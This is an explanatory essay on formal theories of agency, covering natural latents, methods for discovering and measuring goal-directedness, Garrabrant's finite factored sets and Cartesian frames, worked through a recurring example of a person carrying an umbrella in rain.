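The only agents in the theory are Alice and Bob, and each is just the holder of a model. Neither has actions, rewards or goals, so the theorem would apply equally well to two textbooks. Wentworth and Lorell also apply it to successive scientific theories, such as Newton's account of gravity and general relativity. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains everything that relates those parts, then a natural latent of the old theory must have a counterpart in the new one.

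Informal arguments suggest that a wide range of optimised systems will come to use natural latents. A system with little bandwidth benefits from the smallest variable that still connects what it sees to what it predicts, and a system that can't rely on any single input benefits from information that several inputs share. Wentworth studies the form of agents in separate work on selection theorems.

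### Agreeing on the variables

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, but they don't derive the division from anything else. They usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it.

An agent's choice of observables affects which latents it can use. Suppose again that the umbrella always matches the weather. Alice's observables are the weather and the umbrella, while Bob's are the weather and whether the umbrella matches it. Anyone who knows either pair can work out the other, so Alice and Bob can agree on every prediction. But "the umbrella matches" is always true, so it is independent of the weather, and Bob can use a constant as his latent. Alice's latent is "rain", which can't be worked out from Bob's constant.

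Bob's variables are still independent when the person matches the weather with probability 0.9, because that probability is the same in rain and sun. Bob therefore has an exact natural latent, though an empty one, while Alice has none. Garrabrant's theory of partitions came partly from the objection that much of the work lies in choosing the variables, and that a theory which takes them as given hides this work.

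Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words to refer to those latents. They grant that the agents must still do "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents over which parts. Space and time are a sensible place to start, since a person and a robot in the same kitchen both receive their data from particular places at particular moments. But starting there helps less with a language model that has mostly read text.

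### When the predictions agree only approximately

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to show that nearly equal predictions lead to nearly equal natural latents, but they give a counterexample in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

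X₁ is a message of a million random bits, and X₂ is the output of the cable it is sent through. Alice is almost certain that the cable is broken and outputs unrelated noise, while Bob is almost certain that it copies the message perfectly. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. About 50 bits of evidence would therefore persuade either of them of the other's view, which is very little compared with the million bits in the message.

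A constant is nearly a natural latent for Alice, with a mediation error of about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. The whole message is nearly a natural latent for Bob, with a redundancy error of about the same size. Yet Bob's latent contains a million bits of information, while Alice's contains none. With longer messages, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially compared with the gap between the predictions, so no general bound of the kind sought is possible.

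Some commenters doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about the whole brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep "working cable" and "broken cable" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent. That is reasonable for two clearly different hypotheses, but it doesn't provide a theorem for agents whose predictions differ slightly in ways that don't divide so clearly.

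Wentworth and Lorell's partial remedy is to build a latent by resampling, which means drawing a new value of each observable from its distribution given the others. In the cable example, Alice and Bob still disagree about which values of such a latent are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for latents of this kind, though it weakens as the number of observables grows. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, they show that if a latent remains natural when the proportions of a mixture change, it is natural for each distribution in the mixture.

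An older definition of an approximate natural latent allowed the latent to contain random noise, so it didn't have to be a function of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, one without noise exists with a comparable error. Alfred and Jeremy tried to improve the proof's error bound and, after about 20 hours, found a fatal flaw in one step, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A new proof followed about a year after the original.

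### Finding agents among variables

We can also look for agents among the random variables a theory starts from, if we add causes and experiments to the theory. *Discovering agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently, and gives a procedure for finding such systems among the variables.

Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each is paired with a mechanism variable that sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for the choice is the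 mouse's decision rule.

The experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from its choice, then lets it learn over many trials. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its decision rule has responded to a change in the effects of its choices. To find out what the mouse is pursuing, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. An algorithm uses such results to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

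A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water isn't an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat isn't one either, since it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, a training process that rewards an AI system can be an agent even when the finished system, which no longer learns, is not.

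The procedure provably finds the right labels under five assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice available to them. It wrongly labels a person and a robot as a single agent when they have the same goal.

To apply the test to the umbrella, we would need a third variable for whether the person gets wet. With only the weather and the umbrella, nothing in the model is an effect of the umbrella, so the procedure can't identify carrying it as a decision. Even the joint distribution of all three variables wouldn't be enough. We would also have to give the person a leaky umbrella, make sure they knew it leaked, and see whether they still carried it.

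*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. The score measures how much better than random guessing you can predict a system's behaviour if you assume that it pursues a given goal with some level of competence. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. By the same calculation, the person who looks at the sky scores 0.53 bits for the goal of matching the weather, and the person who chooses without looking scores about 0.08.

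The score depends only on what the system does in the actual situation. Someone who follows the weather only out of habit, and so fails the causal test, scores the same 0.53. Someone who fails to match the weather nine times in ten also scores 0.53, because the measure doesn't distinguish reliably missing a goal from reliably reaching it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse in a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path can be the same in each case. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness itself can't be measured objectively.

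The result also depends on the choice of variables. *Discovering agents* acknowledges that if a model leaves out the real goal but includes its direct causes, the algorithm will label those causes as goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame, which includes where we draw the system's boundary, which causal variables we use, and what we count as a goal or as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That doesn't automatically follow, since speed also depends on a frame and physicists can still measure it. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues leave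 even a precise definition of a frame to future work.

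## What does a theory built on partitions say about time and agents?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only once Alice and Bob agree on which variables to use. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) develops a theory without this requirement. It starts with a finite set of possible outcomes and treats every question about them as a variable. The probabilities of the outcomes can then show which questions are more basic, and Garrabrant interprets "more basic" as "earlier in time".

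### Questions and factorizations

A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover it. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk, Garrabrant compares a partition to a question about a hidden element of the set, with one part for each answer. The four outcomes of the umbrella example have 15 partitions, ranging from a question with only one possible answer to "which of the four outcomes is it?". Three of them split the outcomes into two pairs:

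| Outcome | Is it raining? | Is there an umbrella? | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | yes | yes | yes |
| Umbrella, sun | no | yes | no |
| No umbrella, rain | yes | no | no |
| No umbrella, sun | no | no | yes |

A factorization is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one element. Each factor must have more than one part. "Rain" and "umbrella" form a factorization, since each pair of answers leaves one outcome. So do "rain" and "match". For example, if it is raining and the umbrella doesn't match the weather, the person has left it at home. "Umbrella" and "match" form a third. The fourth and last factorization has a single factor, the question "which outcome is it?". The three two-way questions together are not a factorization, because no outcome fits the answers "rain, umbrella, no match".

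The size of a set is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the factorization with a single factor. A set of 8 elements has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of 12 has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't list these numbers, and added them in 2021.

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. On AXRP, Garrabrant describes the factors as independent sources of randomness. If a person's choice to carry an umbrella depends on the rain, the rain and the choice can't both be factors. The rain can be one factor, and the other has to be whatever else goes into the choice.

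### Factor histories

The factor history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. (Garrabrant calls it the history.) If the factors are "rain" and "match", the factor history of "rain" is {rain} and that of "match" is {match}. The factor history of "umbrella" is {rain, match}, because you need both answers to know whether there is an umbrella.

Two definitions follow from this one:

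- Two questions are orthogonal if their factor histories have no factor in common.
- One question is before another if its factor history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's also has at least one more factor.

If we choose "rain" and "match" as the factors, they are orthogonal, and both are strictly before "umbrella". If we choose "rain" and "umbrella" instead, both are strictly before "match".

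MIRI's transcript gives the Game of Life as a larger example. Every cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The starting grid determines everything that follows, so the factors are the starting states of the cells. The factor history of "is this cell alive after one step?" is a block of 9 starting cells, and after two steps, a block of 25. One cell's state is before another's if its block lies inside the other's, and two states are orthogonal if their blocks don't overlap. Garrabrant compares the blocks to the past light cones of physics, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

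### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution respects a factorization if the factors are independent, so that the probability of an element s is a product with one term for each factor b:

P(s) = ∏ P(the part of b that contains s).

The umbrella distribution respects the factors "rain" and "match". Rain has probability 0.3 and a match has probability 0.9. Their product, 0.27, is the probability of "umbrella, rain".

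Orthogonal questions depend on separate independent sources, so they are independent in every such distribution. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets adds the converse and extends both directions to conditional independence. For any partitions X, Y and Z, X is orthogonal to Y given Z if and only if

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

for all parts x, y and z of the three partitions and all distributions that respect the factors. Two questions that share a factor can still be independent in some of these distributions by coincidence, but not in all of them.

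X and Y are "orthogonal given Z" if, for every part E of Z, their conditional factor histories given E have no factor in common. The conditional factor history of X given an event E is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, if we know that E happened, the answers for these factors are enough to answer X. Second, if we combine the answers for these factors from one element of E with the answers for the remaining factors from another, the result is always in E.

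Suppose we learn that the person has an umbrella. Two outcomes remain, "umbrella, rain" and "umbrella, sun". If we combine the rain from the first with the mismatch from the second, we get "no umbrella, rain", which contradicts what we learned. The second condition therefore requires the conditional factor histories of "rain" and "match" to each include both factors. The two questions are no longer orthogonal once we know about the umbrella, which is the right result because a match now implies rain.

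Garrabrant's proof of the converse treats the probabilities of the parts as unknowns, so the probability of any event is a polynomial in them. If X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution, the equation above is an identity between polynomials. Polynomials factor into irreducible polynomials in only one way, much as whole numbers factor into primes, so each shared source of randomness would have to belong to X or Y but not both.

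### Why rain comes before the umbrella

If we have data instead of a factorization, we can check which questions are independent and assume that the independence isn't a coincidence. In the umbrella distribution, rain and a match occur together with probability 0.27 = 0.3 × 0.9, so they are independent. Umbrella and rain also occur together with probability 0.27, but independence would require 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.102. Umbrella and match aren't independent either, because they don't occur together with probability 0.34 × 0.9 = 0.306.

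Garrabrant allows for hidden structure. A model is any finite factored set, possibly larger than the set of outcomes, with a function that gives the outcome for each of its elements. An order counts as inferred only if it holds in every model that fits the facts about independence. For rain and umbrella, the proof is short:

1. "Rain" and "match" are independent, so their factor histories have no factor in common.
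2. Anyone who knows "umbrella" and "match" can work out "rain". Every factor in the history of "rain" is therefore in the history of "umbrella" or "match". By step 1 it isn't in that of "match", so it is in that of "umbrella".
3. By the same argument, every factor in the history of "match" is in that of "umbrella".
4. A match isn't certain, so its factor history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of "umbrella" but not in that of "rain".

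So rain is strictly before the umbrella. The match is also strictly before the umbrella, which makes sense if we think of the match as the person's alertness that morning, since alertness affects the decision but doesn't depend on the weather.

Judea Pearl's method uses causal graphs, which represent variables as points and causes as arrows between them. It can't determine the direction of the arrow from these two variables alone. The method tests whether rain and umbrella are independent. They aren't, so rain may cause the umbrella, the umbrella may cause rain, or something else may cause both. Each of these graphs can reproduce all four probabilities. For example, the probability of "umbrella, rain" is 0.3 × 0.9 with the arrow from rain to umbrella and 0.34 × 0.79 with the arrow reversed, and both come to 0.27. Pearl's method can often find a direction when there are more variables or when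 someone runs an experiment, such as handing out umbrellas to see if it rains.

Garrabrant's extra evidence is that the person makes mistakes equally often in rain and in sun. If we instead try to explain the weather by the umbrella, mismatches occur on 21% of days with an umbrella and 5% of days without one. But a small change in the person's behavior can remove this evidence. If the person carries an umbrella on 20% of sunny days instead of 10%, the match rate is 0.9 in rain and 0.8 in sun. No two of the three questions are then independent, so we can't infer an order, even though the person is still reacting to rain.

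More variables can allow more inferences about time order. Suppose a neighbour sees the person leave, but not the sky, and copies their choice on some mornings. Rain and match are each correlated with the neighbour's umbrella, but each is independent of it given the person's umbrella. Garrabrant proves for a case of this form that rain comes first, then the person's umbrella, then the neighbour's. No factorization of the eight observable outcomes fits, so the example model has twelve elements. The third factor has three values, which here would mean that the neighbour carries an umbrella whatever the person does, carries none whatever the person does, or copies the person. An observer can't tell a copied choice from one the neighbour would have made anyway.

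### Two complaints about causal graphs

MIRI's transcript calls Pearl's work "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein", but Garrabrant has two complaints about it. The first is that a method that starts from "a collection of variables" has already been given much of the answer. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom will reason from the wrong variables, and the method won't correct the mistake. In the umbrella example, a graph of rain and umbrella leaves out the one question that settles their order.

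Nelson Goodman's invented colours illustrate the same complaint. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We can also call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Number and grueness describe the symbol as completely as number and colour do. But number is independent of colour and, in general, not of grueness, so the argument about rain shows that colour is before grueness. Garrabrant concludes that colour is the more primitive concept, and hopes such reasoning could help identify the concepts inside a neural network, whose individual neurons may correspond to variables like grueness. In the umbrella example, the same test favours Bob's variables (weather and match) over Alice's (weather and umbrella).

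Garrabrant's second complaint is that graphs work badly when some variables are functions of others. Many partitions determine one another, so this also blocks the obvious fix for the first complaint, which is to make every partition a variable. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, December 2024) describes the difficulty using two conditions that connect a causal graph to a distribution. The Markov condition requires that whenever the graph separates two variables, they are independent. Faithfulness requires that whenever two variables are independent, possibly given others, the graph separates them. When some variables determine others, there is generally no graph that satisfies both conditions.

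For example, suppose a person checks two weather apps, averages the chances of rain they give, and carries an umbrella with probability equal to the average. The variables are the two forecasts, the average, and whether the person carries the umbrella. If an arrow joins two variables, no other variables can separate them.

- For someone who knows the average, the individual forecasts add no information about the umbrella. Faithfulness therefore forbids an arrow between the umbrella and either forecast.
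- For someone who knows both forecasts, the average adds no information, since they can calculate it. Faithfulness therefore also forbids an arrow between the umbrella and the average.

This leaves the umbrella with no arrows, so by the Markov condition it is independent of everything else. But the umbrella depends on the forecasts, so no graph of these four variables can satisfy both conditions.

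A factored space model replaces the graph with a product of sets, one for each independent source, and every variable is a function on that product. If the apps are independent, the sources here are the first forecast, the second forecast and the random element in the person's decision. The factor history of the average contains both forecasts, and the umbrella's contains all three sources. Given both forecasts, the average has only one possible value, so its factor history is empty and it is orthogonal to the umbrella. Given the average, the umbrella depends only on the random element, so it is orthogonal to the forecasts. The model therefore implies both independences that the graph could not represent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of the fundamental theorem for these models that generalises the one for causal graphs.

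### Two copies of a variable are one variable

On the AXRP podcast, Garrabrant suggests that his deepest disagreement with Pearl may be over "variable non-realism", the view that a variable is nothing more than the information it contains, rather than over determinism. On this view, if X and X′ are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask whether Y depends on X or on X′.

Suppose a rain gauge is never wrong. Someone drawing a causal graph would have one node for "it is raining" and another for "the gauge shows rain", and would have to decide which one the arrow to the umbrella starts from. In a factored set, the two are the same partition because they divide the outcomes in the same way, so they have a single factor history.

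Once we consider a broken gauge, "rain, gauge shows dry" is a possible outcome, and the questions about the rain and the gauge are different partitions of this larger set of outcomes. This answers the objection that rain and a gauge are different things, and that we could break the gauge to find out which one the person responds to. The modeller must still decide which outcomes to include, instead of which variables to list, and Garrabrant's theory takes the set of outcomes as given.

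The view also makes the theory hard to draw. A graph can show ten yes-or-no variables as ten points, but those variables have 1,024 possible combinations of values, and every partition of those combinations is also a variable.

### Fair coins and infinite sets

The inference from independence to orthogonality fails when independence is a coincidence, and round probabilities produce such coincidences. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin and carries an umbrella on heads. Rain is then independent of the umbrella. Rain is also independent of whether the umbrella matches the weather, because it matches half the time whether or not it rains. If both independences were orthogonalities, "rain" would share no factor with "umbrella" or with "match". Since these two questions together determine "rain", its factor history would be empty, which would make it certain whether it rains. No factored set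 can therefore represent both independences as orthogonalities and still leave the rain uncertain.

Garrabrant describes the same problem for four equally likely outcomes and calls it a major obstacle to applying the theory to logical uncertainty. There, a reasoner who can't tell two possibilities apart may well give each a probability of one half. On AXRP, he suggests adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that any two coin flips can be swapped. This rule would allow only distributions in which all the flips have the same bias. He doesn't know whether anything like the fundamental theorem would still hold.

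Infinite sets cause other problems. Suppose there is an endless sequence of days, with one factor for whether it rains on each day, and two questions, "does it rain every day?" and "does it never rain?". In every distribution that respects the factors, the days are independent, so a "yes" to at least one of the questions has probability zero, which makes the two questions independent. But each question depends on every day, so it would be strange to call them orthogonal.

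A smallest set of factors that answers a question may not exist. Suppose each factor is the weather on one day of an endless sequence, and the question is whether it rains on only finitely many days. You can ignore any finite number of days at the start and still answer it. No day belongs to every set that remains, so a smallest set would have to be empty, and an empty set can't answer the question.

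Later work has partly removed this limit. Daniel Filan generalised the results to countable sets, whose elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, though these can still have only finitely many factors. *Countable Factored Spaces* allows countably many factors, for sufficiently well-behaved partitions, but proves only that orthogonality implies independence, not the converse. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) starts from a family of independent random quantities on a general probability space. It characterises the independence that comes from a distribution's structure rather than its exact numbers, and relates this independence to causal graphs.

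Even for finite sets, applying the theory is hard. In 2021, Garrabrant didn't know whether any algorithm could always decide if an order follows from given facts about independence. Models can have any amount of hidden structure, so there is no known point where a search through them could stop. Inference from data also requires a situation that repeats many times, and most of an agent's decisions meet that requirement less well than the umbrella example does.

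### Agents that model themselves

The theory's definitions use only a set, its partitions and a factorization, without any concept of an agent. They apply equally to a person's choice and to a cell in the Game of Life. But Garrabrant developed the theory to study agents that are part of the world and model themselves.

Such an agent's choice seems to depend on its own consequences. If we draw the agent's prediction as an effect of the real outcome, the arrows form a circle, which causal graphs don't allow. Garrabrant proposes treating the prediction as a coarser version of the outcome, with less detail. Determining a coarser partition never takes more factors than determining the finer one, so the prediction can't come later than the outcome.

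Suppose the factors are the weather and whether a gust of wind breaks umbrellas, and a person carries an umbrella exactly when it rains. The choice of whether to carry an umbrella has the factor history {weather}, and so does the coarse outcome, which is whether the person is out in the rain with an umbrella. The full outcome also includes whether the umbrella survives, so its factor history is {weather, gust}. The coarse outcome is therefore no later than the choice, and the choice is strictly before the full outcome.

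Filan objected that predictions can be wrong, in which case a prediction isn't a function of what really happens. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that exact relations can still be useful in a simplified model. The theory therefore has no account of mistaken predictions, such as the one made by the person with the leaky umbrella.

Garrabrant also derives a notion of observation. A partition A "can be thought of as an agent", with its parts as the agent's options, and another partition W covers everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event E if two conditions hold:

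- A is orthogonal to whether E happens, so the choice can't affect it.
- A is orthogonal to W given that E doesn't happen, so in that case the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about.

The agent can then safely choose as if E were certain. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads doesn't observe heads in this sense, because its willingness to pay matters if the coin lands tails. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent doesn't observe the contents, because its choice affects what the predictor put there.

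An agent observes the answer to a question if its choice can be divided into separate choices, one for each answer, that each matter only when that answer is true. Someone who looks at the sky before deciding has a plan for rain and a plan for sun, and the plan for rain makes no difference when it is sunny, so they observe the weather. Someone who decides without looking makes a single choice that matters in both cases, so they do not observe it. Hutter's theory has to assume an input channel, whereas in this theory the difference between looking and not looking follows from which choices matter in which cases.

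The theory is less helpful for working out what would happen if an agent acted differently, which is what the agent most needs to know. To change the answer to a question, Garrabrant changes the factors in the question's history and leaves the others alone. This works only if the answer determines all those factors, and he calls such questions counterfactable. With "rain" and "match" as the factors, "rain" is counterfactable. If it had rained on a day when the person correctly left the umbrella at home, they would have carried it. "Umbrella" isn't counterfactable, because if the person had carried an umbrella that day, either it would have been raining or they would have made a mistake, and the factors don't determine which.

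On AXRP, Garrabrant also defined sub-agents, using the example of a team that affects the world only through its official output. A member is a sub-agent of the team if the member's choices are orthogonal to the world given that output, so that anyone who knows the output would learn nothing more about the world from the team's internal discussions. But orthogonality is symmetric, so if the member is a sub-agent of the team, the world is one too. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent could prevent this. Garrabrant saw no good reason to add a restriction, since part of the aim was to avoid deciding what counts as an agent.

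Garrabrant admitted he was more confused about how to define an agent than before he developed the theory. In his usual definition, the future affects the past, and factored sets were meant to remove such loops. He has what he called "a vague hope" of rescuing the definition with conditional time, which orders questions by their factor histories given some event and can therefore disagree with the unconditional order. An agent might then be something whose internal order of events differs from the order in physics. For example, eating dinner could come before driving to the shop in the agent's internal order, even though the drive comes first in physics.

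## What is an agent in a theory built on agent-environment frames?

Before he turned to partitions, Garrabrant developed the theory of Cartesian frames, which treats an agent more simply, as a set of options. He presented the theory in twelve posts in October and November 2020, starting with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*.

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives a possible world for each pair of options. We can draw a finite frame as a table. Each row is a way the agent can be, each column is a way the environment can be, and each cell is the possible world that results. Mathematicians already called these objects Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because he uses them to describe agency.

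The table has no inputs, outputs or clock, because Garrabrant wants to derive these. His slides, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), list game theory among the theory's sources, alongside Hutter's model and Pearl's work on causality. Game theorists can describe a game as a tree, which shows who moves when and what they know, or as a table, with a row for each complete strategy of one player and a column for each complete strategy of the other. Turning a tree into a table is easy. Garrabrant wants to go the other way, by looking at which cells contain the same world to work out when an agent acts and what it knows.

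### Three umbrella tables

In the first table, the person chooses without seeing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Don't carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A fact about the world, such as "there is an umbrella", is the set of possible worlds where it is true. Garrabrant defines four relations between an agent and a fact:

- The agent can ensure a fact if some row makes it true in every column.
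- The agent can prevent a fact if some row makes it false in every column.
- The agent controls a fact if it can both ensure it and prevent it.
- The agent observes a fact if, for any two rows a and b, there is a row for the plan "a if the fact is true, b if it is false". Wherever the fact is true in this row, the cell must be the same as in a, and wherever it is false, the same as in b.

Four possible worlds make sixteen possible facts, and the person who chooses blind can ensure seven of them. These are "there is an umbrella", "there is no umbrella" and everything that follows from either, such as "there is an umbrella or it is raining". The person controls only whether there is an umbrella. The only facts they observe are those that are true in every world or in none. They don't observe whether it is raining, because the table has no row in which they carry an umbrella in rain and leave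 it behind in sun.

A person who looks first does have that row. The slides build their table from a frame for rainy days and a frame for sunny days, each with two rows. The person picks one row from each, which gives four combinations. The last column of this table is for a third example, in which a meteor may strike before the person is born:

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
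| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

Without the meteor column, the person observes whether it rains. They control whether there is an umbrella and whether the umbrella matches the weather.

Garrabrant calls the rows ways the agent can be, rather than actions, because the frame doesn't determine which rows are basic actions and which are plans made out of them. It seems natural to treat carrying and not carrying as basic, and the last two rows as plans. We could equally treat matching and mismatching as basic, in which case "always carry" becomes the plan to match if it rains and mismatch if it is sunny.

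With the meteor column, the person controls nothing. No row makes "there is an umbrella" true in every column, because there is no umbrella if the meteor strikes. The person can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, they carry an umbrella. We can also delete the column by assuming that no meteor will strike, and the person then regains control.

By Garrabrant's definition, the person also observes whether the meteor strikes, even though they never exist if it does. This is because all four rows have the same cell in the meteor column, so any plan for what to do if it strikes is carried out automatically.

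### What an agent controls, it cannot observe

Garrabrant's first theorem is that no fact is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one column. Suppose the person controlled and observed whether there is an umbrella. Because they control it, one row always gives an umbrella and another never does. Because they observe it, there is also a row for the plan "if there is an umbrella, don't carry one, and if there isn't, carry one". In any column, if this row gives an umbrella, the plan requires that there be none, and if it gives none, the plan requires that there be one. Both cases are contradictory, so the row cannot exist. The same argument works for any fact.

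A slightly stronger result is that an agent can observe a fact only if the column alone determines whether it is true. So if an agent can both observe a fact and ensure it, the fact is true in every cell. But a fact determined by the column may still be unobservable. In the first umbrella table, the column determines whether it rains, but the person can't respond to the rain.

Garrabrant sees a hint of time in the theorem, since what an agent can observe has to come before what it can still control.

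Oddly, the definitions also imply that a bystander whose table has one row and a column for each of the four worlds controls nothing but observes everything. Observing requires a suitable third row for any two rows, and with a single row, that row serves as all three. Swapping the table's rows and columns gives an agent with four rows and one column that can bring about any of the four worlds but observes nothing.

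Garrabrant accepts that this sounds backwards. He uses "observing" a fact to mean being able to make choices depend on it, rather than looking at something like a weather forecast. Someone with no choices has this ability trivially, so an agent can lose observations by gaining options. A person whose only option is to carry an umbrella observes everything. If we add the option of leaving it behind, they observe nothing. If we then add the two plans that depend on the weather, they observe whether it rains.

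Swapping the rows and columns of any frame swaps the agent and the environment. In the first umbrella table, this makes the weather an agent that controls whether it rains. Unlike Hutter's model, a Cartesian frame has no reward to distinguish the agent from the environment, so only the modeller's interpretation makes the rows the agent.

### A person who makes mistakes

The person in the original example looks at the sky and still fails to match the weather on 10 days in 100. A frame has no probabilities, so it has to represent the failures as extra columns, and the result depends on why the person fails.

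Suppose the person sometimes misreads the sky. The columns are then rain and sun, each read correctly or incorrectly, and the rows are the four plans for responding to what the sky looks like. No plan ensures that the person carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, so they don't observe the rain. They still control whether there is an umbrella, because they can ignore the sky and always carry an umbrella or never carry one.

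Now suppose they read the sky correctly but sometimes do the opposite of what they planned. Every row contains all four worlds, so they can't ensure or prevent anything that isn't already settled. But for any two plans, there is still a row for following one in rain and the other in sun.

| Person | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses blind | whether there is an umbrella | nothing |
| Looks, never fails | whether there is an umbrella, whether it matches | whether it rains |
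| Looks, sometimes misreads the sky | whether there is an umbrella | nothing |
| Looks, sometimes does the opposite | nothing | whether it rains |

The two kinds of failure can produce the same four probabilities, so these frames distinguish cases that the joint distribution of weather and umbrella does not. But they don't distinguish a person who fails once in ten days from one who fails once in a million days. By these measures, a person who rarely misreads the sky observes no more than one who never looks.

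Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter*, also notes that the definition is strict. If even one conditional plan is missing from the rows, the agent doesn't observe the fact at all.

### Coarser descriptions

The set of possible worlds can be more or less detailed. A coarser description replaces each cell with a less detailed version of the same world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of someone who may or may not ask for chocolate. The four columns represent what is available: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. The person enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. If the cells record only enjoyment, the columns for oranges and apples become identical, as do the two columns with chocolate. The theory treats identical columns as one, and identical rows too, which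 leaves one column for fruit only and one for fruit with chocolate.

What an agent observes can depend on the level of description. Suppose the possible worlds also include whether the person opened the curtains, which they do only when following one of the two plans that depend on the weather. In rain, "carry only in rain" now leads to "umbrella, rain, curtains open", while "always carry" leads to "umbrella, rain, curtains closed". The two plans no longer lead to the same world when it rains, so the person observes the rain only in a description that leaves out the curtains.

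Garrabrant's example is an AI that has to judge whether a number is prime. The AI counts as observing whether the number is prime if the description covers only its answers, but not if the description also records whether the AI gets hot.

### Teams and commitments

In Hutter's model, the agent is a single computer, and nothing represents an agent inside another agent. Cartesian frames can represent such nesting because we can define many frames on the same set of worlds.

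Shah gives the example of two players who can each press a big red button. The only possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". As a team, the players have two rows, one for each world, and the environment has a single column. The team controls the button. For one of the players, the other is part of the environment:

| | The other presses | The other doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | pressed | pressed |
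| Don't press | pressed | not pressed |

Either player can ensure that someone presses the button, but neither can prevent it, so neither controls it.

We can't reconstruct the team's table from the two players' tables alone. In each player's table, something in the environment may press the button, and that could include a third person. We could reconstruct the team's table if the possible worlds recorded who pressed the button.

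Garrabrant calls each player a subagent of the team. He also calls an agent that has made a commitment a subagent of the agent it was before. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver can take the seaside road, worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or the highway, worth 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. The driver who knows two roads is a subagent of the driver who knows three, as if she had committed to never taking the country road.

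Both relationships fit one definition. A smaller agent is a subagent of a larger one if it is playing a game whose outcome is the larger agent's choice. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* explains that a commitment leaves an agent with fewer options, while a team member has less refined options because its choice settles only part of what the team does. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relationship combines the two. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, and the smaller agent is then a member of the team that remains.

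Two different agents can be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the choice to Bob. She is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which chooses between cake and pie. But if Alice commits to not leaving the choice to Bob, she also chooses between cake and pie. Her table is then equivalent to the team's, so the team is a subagent of Alice.

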